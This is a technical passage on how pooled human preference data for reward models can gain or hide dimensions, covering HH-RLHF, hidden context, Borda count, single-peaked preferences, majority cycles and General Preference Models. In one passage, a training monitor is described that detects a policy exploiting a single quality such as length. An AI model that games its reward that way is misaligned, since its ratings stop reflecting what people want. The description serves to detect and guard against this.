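In the equal mix, compliance and quality look unrelated, so an analyst would count two dimensions even though each context has only one. Parallel analysis doesn't help, because the pooled eigenvalues are exactly those of unrelated scales. The meaning of the first component also depends on the mix. It is the sum of the two scores when 75% of the prompts are harmless and their difference when 25% are, yet the eigenvalues are the same in both cases. Near an equal mix, a few extra prompts of one type determine whether the sum or the difference comes first.

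The pooled scales are uncorrelated but not independent. If the scores are normally distributed within each context, their squares correlate at 0.8² = 0.64 in the pool, whereas the squares of independent scores would correlate at zero. A plot of the pooled data is shaped like an X. The correlation matrix is the same as it would be for independent scores, so no rule for choosing how many eigenvalues to keep can detect this shape.

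One number per answer is enough to describe these data if the description also includes the context. Principal components have fixed weights, so they can't represent a weight that changes sign with the context, and a second component captures the variation that the first one misses.

### Mean shift

Pooling can also hide a dimension. Suppose two scales each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated within each of two contexts, but their means are (−1, −1) in one context and (1, 1) in the other. In an equal mix, the difference between the context means adds ½ × ½ × 2 × 2 = 1 to each variance and to the covariance. The pooled variances are then 2 and the covariance is 1, so the pooled correlation is 0.5.

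The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, as for any two scales that correlate at 0.5, so factor analysis would yield one factor. This is right in a sense, because that factor is the context, but it doesn't describe how people judge answers to prompts of one type, where the two scales vary independently. If five scales shift together in this way, the first eigenvalue is 3.0 and parallel analysis retains one factor.

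The correlation falls quickly as the gap shrinks. A gap of one standard deviation instead of two gives a correlation of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and a gap of half a standard deviation gives 0.06. An uneven mix also weakens the correlation, to 0.36/1.36 = 0.26 for a gap of two standard deviations and a 90/10 mix. The means can also move in opposite directions, which produces a negative correlation or cancels a positive one that exists within each context.

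An analyst can calculate an upper limit on the effect without knowing the context means. If a is the share of one scale's variance that lies between contexts, and b is the same share for the other scale, the context means can contribute at most √(a × b) to the correlation. In HelpSteer2, 7% of the variance in correctness lies between prompts. Even if all the variance in helpfulness also lay between prompts, differences between prompt means could account for at most √0.07 = 0.26 of the 0.94 correlation between the two scales, so most of the correlation must come from differences among answers to the same prompt. For coherence and complexity, with shares of 8% and 64%, the limit is 0.23, which is large enough to matter for two scales that depend on the task.

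A table of differences between two answers to the same prompt avoids the mean shift if the analyst orders the answers randomly, because the average difference is then zero in every context. Always subtracting the rejected answer from the preferred one brings the shift back, because the average difference then reflects what raters favoured in each context. Random ordering doesn't prevent a sign reversal.

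### Changing weights

Raters may also attend to different attributes in different contexts. Suppose they judge only helpfulness on ordinary prompts and only safety on dangerous ones. Let h and s be the differences between two answers in helpfulness and safety, uncorrelated and each with variance 1. The relevant table has a row for each comparison and a column for each attribute, and each cell holds the difference in that attribute multiplied by the weight raters gave it.

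| | Variance of weighted h | Variance of weighted s | Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts (weights 1 and 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Dangerous prompts (weights 0 and 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Equal mix | ½ | ½ | ½ and ½ |

Judgements within each context have one dimension, but the pooled judgements have two of equal size. Whether the second dimension is spurious depends on what the analyst wants to know.

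When the weights on helpfulness and safety change with the type of prompt, people are judging two attributes. An analyst who leaves out safety can only guess at the verdicts on dangerous prompts, and changing the sign or scale of a helpfulness score doesn't turn it into a safety score. The sign reversal is different because compliance alone predicts quality once the analyst knows the type of prompt.

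Two is a misleading answer if the question is what rule people apply. Each verdict in the example depends on a single attribute, and no rater gives up helpfulness to gain safety. An analyst might still use the pooled data to estimate how much helpfulness raters would trade for safety. If the differences are normally distributed and raters make no mistakes, a score of h + s that doesn't use the context picks the preferred answer 75% of the time on both types of prompt. A score of h alone is right 100% of the time on ordinary prompts and 50% on dangerous ones, which also averages 75%. Any other non-negative weighting gives the same average. Held-out accuracy on the equal mix therefore can't distinguish a score that balances helpfulness and safety from one that leaves out safety. Bradley–Terry training would produce equal weights in this example, but these would reflect the mix of prompts rather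 than any rater's judgement.

A reward model that can distinguish dangerous prompts from ordinary ones doesn't need separate outputs for helpfulness and safety. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so one score can follow safety on dangerous prompts and helpfulness on the rest without contradiction.

The disagreement between the two readings would matter less if the data included prompts where both attributes count. For example, a rater might want both a direct answer and a warning in response to a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller. If raters weigh the two attributes against each other on such prompts, a single context has two dimensions, and pooling didn't create the second. Without such prompts, it is reasonable to conclude that people care about helpfulness and safety, but the data don't support the claim that they trade one against the other.

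### The two halves of HH-RLHF

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a dataset that combines judgements made under two sets of instructions. For the helpful half, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. Pooling the raw choices without reversing those from the harmless half creates a sign reversal that comes only from the coding.

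The proportions also vary with the version of the data. The first stage of collection has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A later stage adds 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the last adds 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Harmlessness comparisons make up 49% of the first stage but 27% of all stages combined. If the correlations were +0.8 in the helpfulness data and −0.8 in the harmlessness data, as in the hypothetical example, that change would raise the pooled correlation from 0.02 to 0.37 and the first eigenvalue from 1.02 to 1.37.

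Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other. If the halves rewarded unrelated attributes, as in the example of changing weights, a model trained on one would get about 50% on the other. A result well below 50% means there was a sign reversal, in which something the model learned to reward in one half, plausibly refusal, counted against an answer in the other.

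Models trained on both halves still learned to help with ordinary requests and to refuse harmful ones. Larger models did better on both halves at once and were less sensitive to the mixing proportions. The most likely reason is that the models could infer from the prompts which instructions applied, even though nobody labelled this conditioning variable. The same variable can therefore add a dimension to a principal component analysis of the pooled answers with little effect on the performance of a reward model that reads the prompt.

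The prompts and the instructions both differ between the halves, so comparing the halves can't show which one causes the reversal. *Safe RLHF* (2023) separates them by having annotators rank the same two answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In its example, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and the fuller, better-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Such data show how the two attributes are related on a fixed set of prompts, but not how annotators would combine them in an overall choice, because annotators are told to treat each attribute independently.

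### Hidden context and the Borda count

A reward model can't adapt to a variable it doesn't receive as input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a variable hidden context if it affects people's judgements. The most common example is the rater's identity. Others are the objective raters followed, the date, and momentary errors of judgement.

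Their main theoretical result is that, when hidden context is present, a Bradley–Terry model's scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate credit for every rival that a voter ranks below it. For pairwise comparisons, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives. The result assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

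This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted chances of winning add up to the same total as its actual chances. (Many developers add a penalty on large scores, which makes the two totals differ slightly but doesn't change the ranking.) An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its total must also be higher. Although the model gets every answer's total right, it can still get individual matches wrong.

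Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers, which amounts to three groups of raters:

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. A has the highest average value and beats each of the others more than half the time. But the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, because B wins (40% + 90%)/2 = 65% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%. The model also fits these win rates badly. It predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, when the actual rate is 40%, and that B beats C 76% of the time, when the actual rate is 90%.

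Within each group, one score per answer explains every choice. In the pooled results, one score is not enough, because the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2.2 instead of zero. A method that allows several scores per answer would use a second dimension, even though every rater's preferences are consistent.

B's lead over A also depends on C being an option. Without C, A wins 60% of the remaining comparisons and gets the higher score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as happens to A. It also reports the objection that voting is a poor analogy because elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible answers and changes as developers collect data. The Borda ranking therefore depends on which answers the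 developers happened to sample.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the scores still rank answers by their average value if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer. In general, though, no method can recover the average from comparisons alone. Suppose everyone values answer X at 0, while half of the raters value Y at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. If the values were 1 and −3 instead, Y's average would be −1. Y gets exactly half the votes in both cases, so more comparisons would not distinguish them.

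### Measuring hidden context by its variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context without knowing what it is. Their reward model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that

P(X beats Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 1 between the means, X wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% if both are 2. The comparisons contain information about σ because an answer that half the raters love and half dislike wins about half its matches against strong and weak opponents alike. A single score can't reproduce that pattern.

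The diagnostic is r², the variance of the mean scores across answers divided by the sum of that variance and the average σ². It uses the same identity as the pooled covariance, with individual answers in place of contexts. An r² of 1 means the prompt and answer fully determine the score, and lower values mean something else affects the judgements. In a second version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores instead of fitting a normal distribution.

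The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF. They also measured how often an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to produce output it was trained to avoid.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matches human choices on helpfulness | r², normal version | r², ten-score version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
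| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest for the combined labels, as expected if mixed objectives act as hidden context. The absolute values mean little, because an r² of 0.53 indicates a single objective in the ten-score version but two conflicting objectives in the normal version. An analyst therefore needs a comparison dataset analysed in the same way. A low r² also doesn't show how many contexts there are, since careless raters, two opposed groups and ten groups with different tastes could all produce the same value.

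An appendix reports that, with the original labels, the reward models inferred from the prompt which objective applied, as Bai and colleagues' models had. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective, so that the prompt no longer revealed the objective. When GPT-3.5 applied the same objective as the human raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers. The test shows that the diagnostic responds to a conflict the researchers deliberately hid, not that the original dataset contains a hidden conflict of that size.

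The relabelling may also explain why the harmlessness model matches human choices on helpfulness at chance level, whereas Bai and colleagues found results well below chance. A model trained on harmlessness labels for ordinary prompts is less likely to learn that refusing is always good. If this explanation is right, the below-chance result in the original data came at least partly from the difference in prompts. But the two studies also used different language models, so the explanation is uncertain.

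Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, later tested the approach on natural disagreements. They used individual judgements from HelpSteer2, including those its developers had filtered out, and from MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons with four raters each. Raters diverged on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref. The researchers then measured how well each model's output identified strongly divisive pairs, using the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair ranks above a pair on which raters agreed. Guessing gives 0.5.

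| Model | Detects divisive pairs, MultiPref | Detects divisive pairs, HelpSteer2 | Predicts choices, MultiPref | Predicts choices, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all raters' labels | 0.438 | 0.489 | 64.8% | 67.8% |
| Mean and variance, original training method | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53.3% | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, revised training method | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66.4% | 68.4% |

The original method barely detects divisive pairs and predicts choices much less accurately than Bradley–Terry. The revised method also learns from ties and from the strength of each preference, and it allows the scores of similar answers to vary together. These changes restore the accuracy, but the method still detects divisive pairs only modestly well. A model that predicts the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, the best result on that dataset. A value of 0.65 is too low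 to classify individual pairs with any confidence, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe these models as effective. The variance may help compare whole datasets, but it is a poor substitute for asking several people to judge the same pair.

The researchers also read samples of divisive pairs to find out why people disagreed. In HelpSteer2, verbosity played a part in 44% of them, format in 32%, errors in 24%, and an underspecified task in 22%. A pair can have several causes. In one case, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One answer describes the server's virtues, and the other starts acting as the server. How a rater interprets such a prompt is a conditioning variable that no dataset records. The researchers inferred these causes from the texts, which can't show whether a rater who chose the shorter answer would do so again.

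### Preferences that flip with the stated context

Researchers can also build the conditioning variable into the data. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal, in which each pair of answers appears twice, with different contexts and opposite preferences. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer offers nutritional and historical facts, and the second discusses the economics of the pizza industry. The first is preferred if the essay is for a nutrition class, and the second if it is for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data. People checked 100 samples from each of two versions and agreed with 97% and 95% of the labels.

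A score that ignores the context must get exactly one verdict right in each matched pair, so its accuracy is 50%. Nine models tested without the context scored between 49% and 52%. When the researchers supplied a one-sentence criterion, accuracy rose to between 68% and 98.5%. A reward model they had trained on similar examples scored highest, and the best model without that training reached 92.5%. An analyst who had only the verdicts would mistake these data for noise, although nearly every verdict is predictable with the criterion.

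The data fit two of the descriptions above. The verdict on a given pair reverses because the context shifts weight from one attribute to another. The answers can vary in one dimension or two, depending on which ones the dataset contains. If every pair compares a factual essay with an economic one, more of one attribute always means less of the other, and the table of differences has rank one. Adding essays with both attributes, or neither, raises the rank to two. Pairs chosen to produce reversals leave out the comparisons that would separate the attributes.

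Pitis and colleagues built the reversals into their dataset, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how often they do. Their results on existing data suggest a smaller effect. For 1,000 votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), GPT-4 wrote a plausible context for each prompt and pair of answers. Adding these contexts raised the accuracy of their reward model from 77.2% to 78.1%, and that of most other models by one to eight percentage points. GPT-4's guesses may not match what the voters had in mind, so the true contexts could have a larger effect.

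AI judges don't always apply the context they are given. One reward model agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 72% of the time when told to rate answers at random, and also when told to prefer bad answers. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the voters 39% of the time when told to prefer bad answers. A judge that ignores its instructions makes the contexts look more alike than they are. Anyone who relabels data with an AI model to separate two objectives, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did, therefore has to check that the labels change when the instructions do.

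The opposite mistake is to choose the context after seeing which answer won. When GPT-4 could see the winner before writing the context, the reward model's accuracy on the same votes rose from 78.1% to 90.9%. Pitis and colleagues point out that in the extreme case the context could name the preferred answer, which would make prediction perfect. Splitting data into ever finer contexts distorts a count of dimensions in a similar way. A context with a single comparison has only one direction of preference, so an analyst can make any dataset one-dimensional by dividing it far enough.

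## How single-peaked preferences, rating cut-offs and pooled cycles add dimensions

Extra dimensions can appear even if raters judge every answer under the same conditions. Principal component analysis and factor analysis describe each rating as a weighted sum, so a single component can only represent a straight-line relation. If raters prefer answers of medium length, or turn a graded impression into a yes or no, the relation curves or jumps, and another component is needed to fit it. Averaging over raters who rank the same answers differently can also add a dimension, or even produce preferences that form a cycle when no individual rater's do.

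### Raters with an ideal length

Suppose raters care only about length. Each has an ideal length t and gives an answer of length x the score −(x − t)², which is highest at the ideal and falls on either side. Psychologists call such preferences single-peaked, and call the model an ideal-point or unfolding model. Expanding the square gives

−(x − t)² = −x² + 2xt − t².

The t² term is the same for every answer a rater scores, so subtracting each rater's mean removes it. Of the two remaining terms, one is the same for all raters and the other multiplies the answer's length by the rater's ideal, so the table has rank two if there are at least three lengths and two ideals. Subtracting each answer's mean as well removes the shared term and leaves 2(x − mean length)(t − mean ideal), which has rank one.

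The table below shows three raters and five answers, with lengths in hundreds of words, after subtracting each rater's mean.

| Rater's ideal | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 | Length 4 | Length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | −3 | −10 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 5 | −10 | −3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean of the three | −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

Subtracting the bottom row leaves 8, 4, 0, −4, −8 for the first rater, zeros for the second, and −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 for the third. Without this subtraction, the raters with ideals 1 and 5 correlate at −0.84, and each correlates at 0.28 with the middle rater. The eigenvalues are then 1.84, 1.16 and 0, so the eigenvalue-above-one rule keeps two dimensions. Subtracting the answer means also reduced the rank from two to one in the wasps' nest example, but those raters responded to two properties of the answers, whereas these respond only to length.

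The shared component is the average taste for medium length, and the other component is the disagreement. Their sizes depend on how far apart the raters' ideal lengths are. Disagreement accounts for 88% of the variation here, but would account for only 32% if the ideals were 2.5, 3 and 3.5. An analyst should subtract both sets of means to count the things raters disagree about, but keep the shared component and describe it as a curve in length to predict ratings.

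Subtracting each rater's mean and each output's mean leaves exactly one dimension only if scores fall with the square of the distance between the output and the rater's ideal. If five raters with ideals from 1 to 5 each take off one point per unit of distance, four dimensions remain, although the first accounts for 90% of the remaining variation.

Coombs and Kao (1960), in *On a Connection between Factor Analysis and Multidimensional Unfolding*, found that if people have ideal points in a space of r dimensions, factor analysis of their preferences yields r + 1. Van Schuur and Kiers (1994), in *Why Factor Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts*, warned that a single concept with two opposite ends can produce two factors for the same reason. An analyst of political attitudes, for example, might conclude that left-wing and right-wing views are independent when they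 are opposite ends of one scale.

Plotting the five answers on the two components can reveal the problem. Apart from scale, their coordinates are (−2, −2), (−1, 1), (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, −2). The points form an arch because the second coordinate is 2 minus the square of the first. Ecologists see the same arch when they plot sites along a gradient such as temperature, where each species does best at a certain point. If the square of the first component predicts the second well, one property with a curved effect may explain both. A separate property unrelated to length would scatter the points away from the curve.

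Ideal points also affect pairwise comparisons. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with these scores, the log-odds that a rater prefers X to Y are 2(x_X − x_Y)(t − m), where m is the midpoint of the two lengths. The rater is more likely to prefer the longer answer if the midpoint is below the ideal and the shorter one if it is above. The pair's average length is therefore a conditioning variable that reverses the effect of length, and the overall effect can be zero even if length decides every choice. The near-zero correlation between helpfulness and verbosity in HelpSteer2 could mean that raters did not care about verbosity or that they preferred a medium amount. Plotting average helpfulness at each level of verbosity would help distinguish the two.

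### Yes/no questions with different cut-offs

Coarse ratings can split one quality into two dimensions. Suppose raters answer ten yes/no questions about each AI answer. Five are lenient, such as whether the answer is usable, and 90% of answers pass each one. The other five are strict, such as whether an expert could have written it, and 10% pass each one. For each question, the rater forms a graded impression of the answer and says yes if it exceeds that question's cut-off. The impressions are normally distributed, and every pair correlates at 0.6, so one factor explains all the correlations.

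| | Two lenient or two strict questions | One lenient and one strict | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the impressions | 0.60 | 0.60 | 6.4 and nine of 0.4 |
| Correlation of the yes/no answers | 0.32 | 0.11 | 2.8, 1.8 and eight of 0.7 |

The yes/no answers have two eigenvalues above 1, and parallel analysis would also keep both with a few hundred rows. After rotation, one factor covers the lenient questions and the other covers the strict ones. An analyst might name the factors "basic adequacy" and "excellence", although the questions differ only in their cut-offs. Psychologists call these difficulty factors because they were first found in ability tests, where easy and hard questions formed separate factors.

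Rating cut-offs can add dimensions because a question that 90% of answers pass can't correlate strongly with one that 10% pass. Even if the same impression decided both questions without error, their correlation would be only √(0.1 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.9)) = 0.111. If two different impressions decided them and correlated at 0.6, it would be 0.108. The ordinary correlation between a lenient and a strict question is therefore almost useless for measuring how closely they are related.

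The tetrachoric correlation estimates the correlation of the underlying impressions instead. The share of yes answers to each question gives that question's cut-off on a normal curve, and the estimate is the correlation that reproduces how often both answers are yes. The polychoric correlation does the same for scales with more than two levels. With enough data, every tetrachoric correlation in this example would be 0.6, and factor analysis would find one factor.

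These estimates need far more data than ordinary correlations. In the example, only about one answer in 4,200 passes a given strict question and fails a given lenient one. A sample of 1,000 answers will usually contain none, and the estimate then goes to 1 or depends on how the software handles an empty cell. The method also assumes that the impressions are normally distributed, and the resulting matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which a true correlation matrix cannot have. If a factor disappears when the analyst switches to tetrachoric correlations, different cut-offs are a plausible explanation, but only if the sample is large enough to estimate those correlations reliably.

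When most ratings are at the top of a scale, as they are for coherence in HelpSteer2, the scale behaves like a lenient question. Polychoric correlations computed from the individual ratings would show how much this weakens the correlation between coherence and helpfulness.

The same thing happens if the columns are raters instead of questions. When people label answers as acceptable or not, strict raters correlate more with each other than with lenient raters, even if everyone would rank the answers in the same order. The table then seems to contain two types of rater. Subtracting each rater's average doesn't help, because computing a correlation already does that. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem if raters have to choose, since a strict rater can still prefer one of two answers they would label unacceptable.

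### Majorities that run in a circle

Pooling raters' choices can add a dimension that no single rater's choices have. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers, one as A-B-C, another as B-C-A, and the last as C-A-B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This cycle is known as Condorcet's paradox.

Each of the three answers wins half of its comparisons on average, so the Bradley–Terry model gives them all the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison. The actual log-odds are ln 2 = 0.69 in one direction around the cycle and −0.69 in the other.

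| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| B | −0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |

The three rows sum to zero, but no row is a multiple of another, so the rank is two. Assigning one score to each answer cannot reproduce any of this variation.

A model that can represent the cycle predicts 67% of individual choices correctly, compared with 56% for the best strict ranking. But a model that knows which group each rater belongs to can predict every choice correctly with one score per answer in each group, so the gain doesn't show that any individual rater's preferences are circular. The cycle persists even when the groups are unequal, as long as each includes fewer than half of the raters.

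Raters with different ideal lengths could not have produced this cycle if they always chose the answer closer to their ideal. Suppose B has the middle length. No rater ranks B last, because at least one of the other two is always further from the ideal. Everyone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer B to C, and so A to C. If a majority prefers A to B, the same majority prefers A to C, so C can't beat A. The same argument rules out a cycle in the opposite direction. A majority cycle that isn't caused by errors therefore shows that raters differ in more than their ideal point on one scale.

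### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model to fit tables like this one. It gives each answer one or more blocks of two numbers, (a, b). With one block, the log-odds that X beats Y are

a_X × b_Y − b_X × a_Y.

With more blocks, the model adds these terms, using weights it computes from the prompt. If b is the same for every answer, the expression becomes b × (a_X − a_Y), which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the blocks are instead points on a circle of radius 1, the expression is the sine of the angle from X to Y. Placing A, B and C 120 degrees apart gives 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A. Multiplying this by a weight of 0.80 gives the 0.69 in the table.

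One block can therefore represent either a ranking or a cycle, so counting blocks doesn't give the number of cycles. Even for the Bradley–Terry model, there is more than one plausible way to count dimensions. Zhang and colleagues list it as having dimension 1, because each answer has one free number, but its embedding in their own model has length 2.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a version of the model with known features for every answer and at most r blocks. They prove limits on how much a system loses while it learns from comparisons, and for one of their algorithms the limit grows with the square root of r. They assume r is known in advance, so their theory shows how much more data additional blocks may require but doesn't help an analyst decide how many blocks there are.

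A cycle and a clear winner do not fit into one block together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that at least two blocks are necessary. If one answer beats all the others, they must all lie within half a turn of it in the same direction. Answers within half a turn always form a consistent ranking, so they can't cycle. Huang and colleagues also prove that for any fixed number of blocks, there is some cycle to which the model can't add a winner. Their own model avoids this by adding an ordinary score to the blocks:

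log-odds that X beats Y = (r_X − r_Y) + cyclic part.

They tested it on artificial data in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to identify the winner, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. Half of the six possible comparisons involve the winner, so a model that gets those right and is at chance on the others scores 75%. The model with the added score learned the winner faster than a two-block General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. A one-block General Preference Model never learned the cycle.

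### Gains on ordinary data

The improvements are smaller when the training data are not constructed cycles. Huang and colleagues trained each type of model on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model mostly has to pick the best of four answers.

| Model | Average accuracy, 2 billion parameters | Average accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
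| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, one block | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| General Preference Model, two blocks | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| Score plus one block | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| Score plus two blocks | 57.1% | 70.7% |

Blocks alone hardly help. Adding a score to one block gains 1.7 percentage points over Bradley–Terry with the smaller model and 0.9 with the larger one. But removing other parts of the design, such as the prompt-dependent weights, changed the average by between −1.1 and +0.6 points, so the 0.9-point gain is not clearly larger than the effect of incidental design choices.

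Huang and colleagues emphasise the questions with several equally good answers, on which the larger model with an added score reached 74.5% and Bradley–Terry reached 73.5%. All the reported results on these questions are multiples of 1/102, so the two differ by one question.

Developers can also use these models to train an AI system. Zhang and colleagues compared their model with Bradley–Terry as a source of training signals and had GPT-4-turbo judge the results. In the third round of their own training method, using the 8-billion-parameter versions, their model raised the win rate from 38.6% to 41.5% but made the answers 65% longer. After a correction for length, the win rate was 39.0%, lower than the 40.4% with Bradley–Terry.

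*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. The AI system writes eight answers to each prompt. For every block, the algorithm averages each answer's scores against the other seven, rescales these averages so that all blocks vary equally, and adds them up using the prompt's weights. Training makes answers with high totals more likely. A monitor also checks whether one block's share of the variance is growing, which may mean that the system is exploiting a single quality such as length. If the share is growing, the monitor reduces that block's weight and slows the training.

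With an 8-billion-parameter preference model, the trained system reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, again with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. The same kind of reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward model reached 41.9%. The researchers also varied the number of blocks:

| Size of preference model | 1 block | 2 blocks | 3 blocks | 4 blocks | 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 39.9% | 47.3% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 49.8% |
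| 8 billion parameters | 44.2% | 51.9% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 55.7% |

Umer and colleagues attribute the peak at three blocks to the number of qualities that the Skywork data distinguish. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. These results therefore can't distinguish three blocks from four or six.

The rise in win rate from one block to three is far too large to be sampling error on the benchmark, but the extra blocks may not be the only cause. The method also rescales the blocks against each other and monitors their shares of variance, which only matters with two or more blocks. With three blocks, using one common scale lowers the win rate to 52.3%, and switching off the monitor instead lowers it by 3.7 points. Both versions still do better than one block.

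The best number of blocks also differs between studies that used versions of the Skywork data. With 8-billion-parameter models, Zhang and colleagues got their best results from four blocks (an embedding length of 8) and Umer and colleagues from three, while Huang and colleagues found that, without an added score, neither one nor two blocks beat Bradley–Terry. The studies used different benchmarks and training methods, which evidently affect the best number even when the comparisons are largely the same.

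### Cycles within one rater or only in the pool

Developers need to know whether each rater's preferences are circular or only the pooled ones are. In the example with three groups, no single answer is best for the pool. Game-theoretic training methods search for a mixture of answers that no alternative beats on average, which here is A, B and C a third of the time each. A developer who knew each user's group could instead always give each user their first choice. If every user had circular preferences, knowing the group wouldn't help.

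The cycles that Zhang and colleagues built from UltraFeedback are pooled, because the rated quality changes from one comparison to the next. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The model doesn't receive the rated quality as a conditioning variable. Once that quality is known, ordinary scores explain every comparison.

Zhang and colleagues also give examples that they say show cycles without a change of criteria. Ratings on one scale can't form a cycle, because numbers have an order. A cycle must come from how someone combines several scales, for instance by preferring whichever answer scores higher on more of them. If A, B and C score 3, 2 and 1 on one scale, 1, 3 and 2 on another, and 2, 1 and 3 on a third, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three scales. The scales play the same role as the groups of raters in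 a pooled cycle. A person who judged this way would have circular preferences, but the ratings don't show that anyone does.

Better benchmark results are not evidence of cycles either, because a model with one score per answer could in principle pick the best of four answers every time. Giving each answer more than one number may help because it makes the model more flexible or easier to train.

The part of the model that Huang and colleagues call cyclic doesn't measure cycles reliably. It is purely cyclic only if the embeddings average zero. Otherwise, some answers do better than others against the average opponent, which amounts to a ranking. For one model trained on the Skywork data, the average was (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53 on a scale from 0 (the embeddings balance out) to 1 (they are all identical). Some of what was labelled cyclic in that model was probably ordinary ranking.

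Their training method also gives the cyclic part little weight. In round t, the ranking part has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 − 1/√t, so the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and 42% of its full weight in the third. With the smaller preference model, this schedule gave a length-corrected win rate of 44.75%, 1.75 points higher than using full weights throughout.

The method of Umer and colleagues removes cycles completely, because it averages each answer's scores against the other answers. In the three-answer example, A scores 0.69 against B and −0.69 against C, which average to zero, and the scores for B and C also average to zero. A balanced cycle therefore has no effect on training. The average within each block is exactly the part of the table that one score per answer can reproduce, so the gain of nearly 15 points did not come from the ability to represent cycles.

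Individual raters could still have circular preferences. Papers on these models often cite Tversky's 1969 experiments, which found cycles in some people's choices between gambles and between college applicants. One explanation is that people ignore small differences. Suppose A is slightly more accurate than B, B is slightly more accurate than C, and the more accurate answers are longer. A rater who chooses the shorter answer unless the gap in accuracy is large will prefer B to A and C to B, but A to C if the gap between those two is large enough. This could plausibly happen with AI answers, but evidence about gambles doesn't show how often it does.

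Testing whether individual raters have circular preferences requires the same person to judge all three pairs. If a different random rater judges each pair in the three-group example, the results form a cycle one-third of the time, whereas a single rater who makes no mistakes never produces one. A rater with a consistent ranking who gets each comparison wrong with probability e produces a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 16% if e is 0.2. A higher rate than mistakes can explain would be evidence of circular preferences within raters. Asking each rater to repeat some comparisons gives an estimate of e and shows whether the same cycle recurs.

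## Counting features and reasons in pairwise choices

A pairwise comparison records which answer a rater chose but not why. To count what raters responded to, researchers either look for features of the text that predict the choice or ask a language model to suggest reasons for it. Both approaches have produced lists of roughly 20 to 30 items for common datasets. The length of a list depends heavily on the researchers' settings, and its items aren't necessarily independent dimensions.

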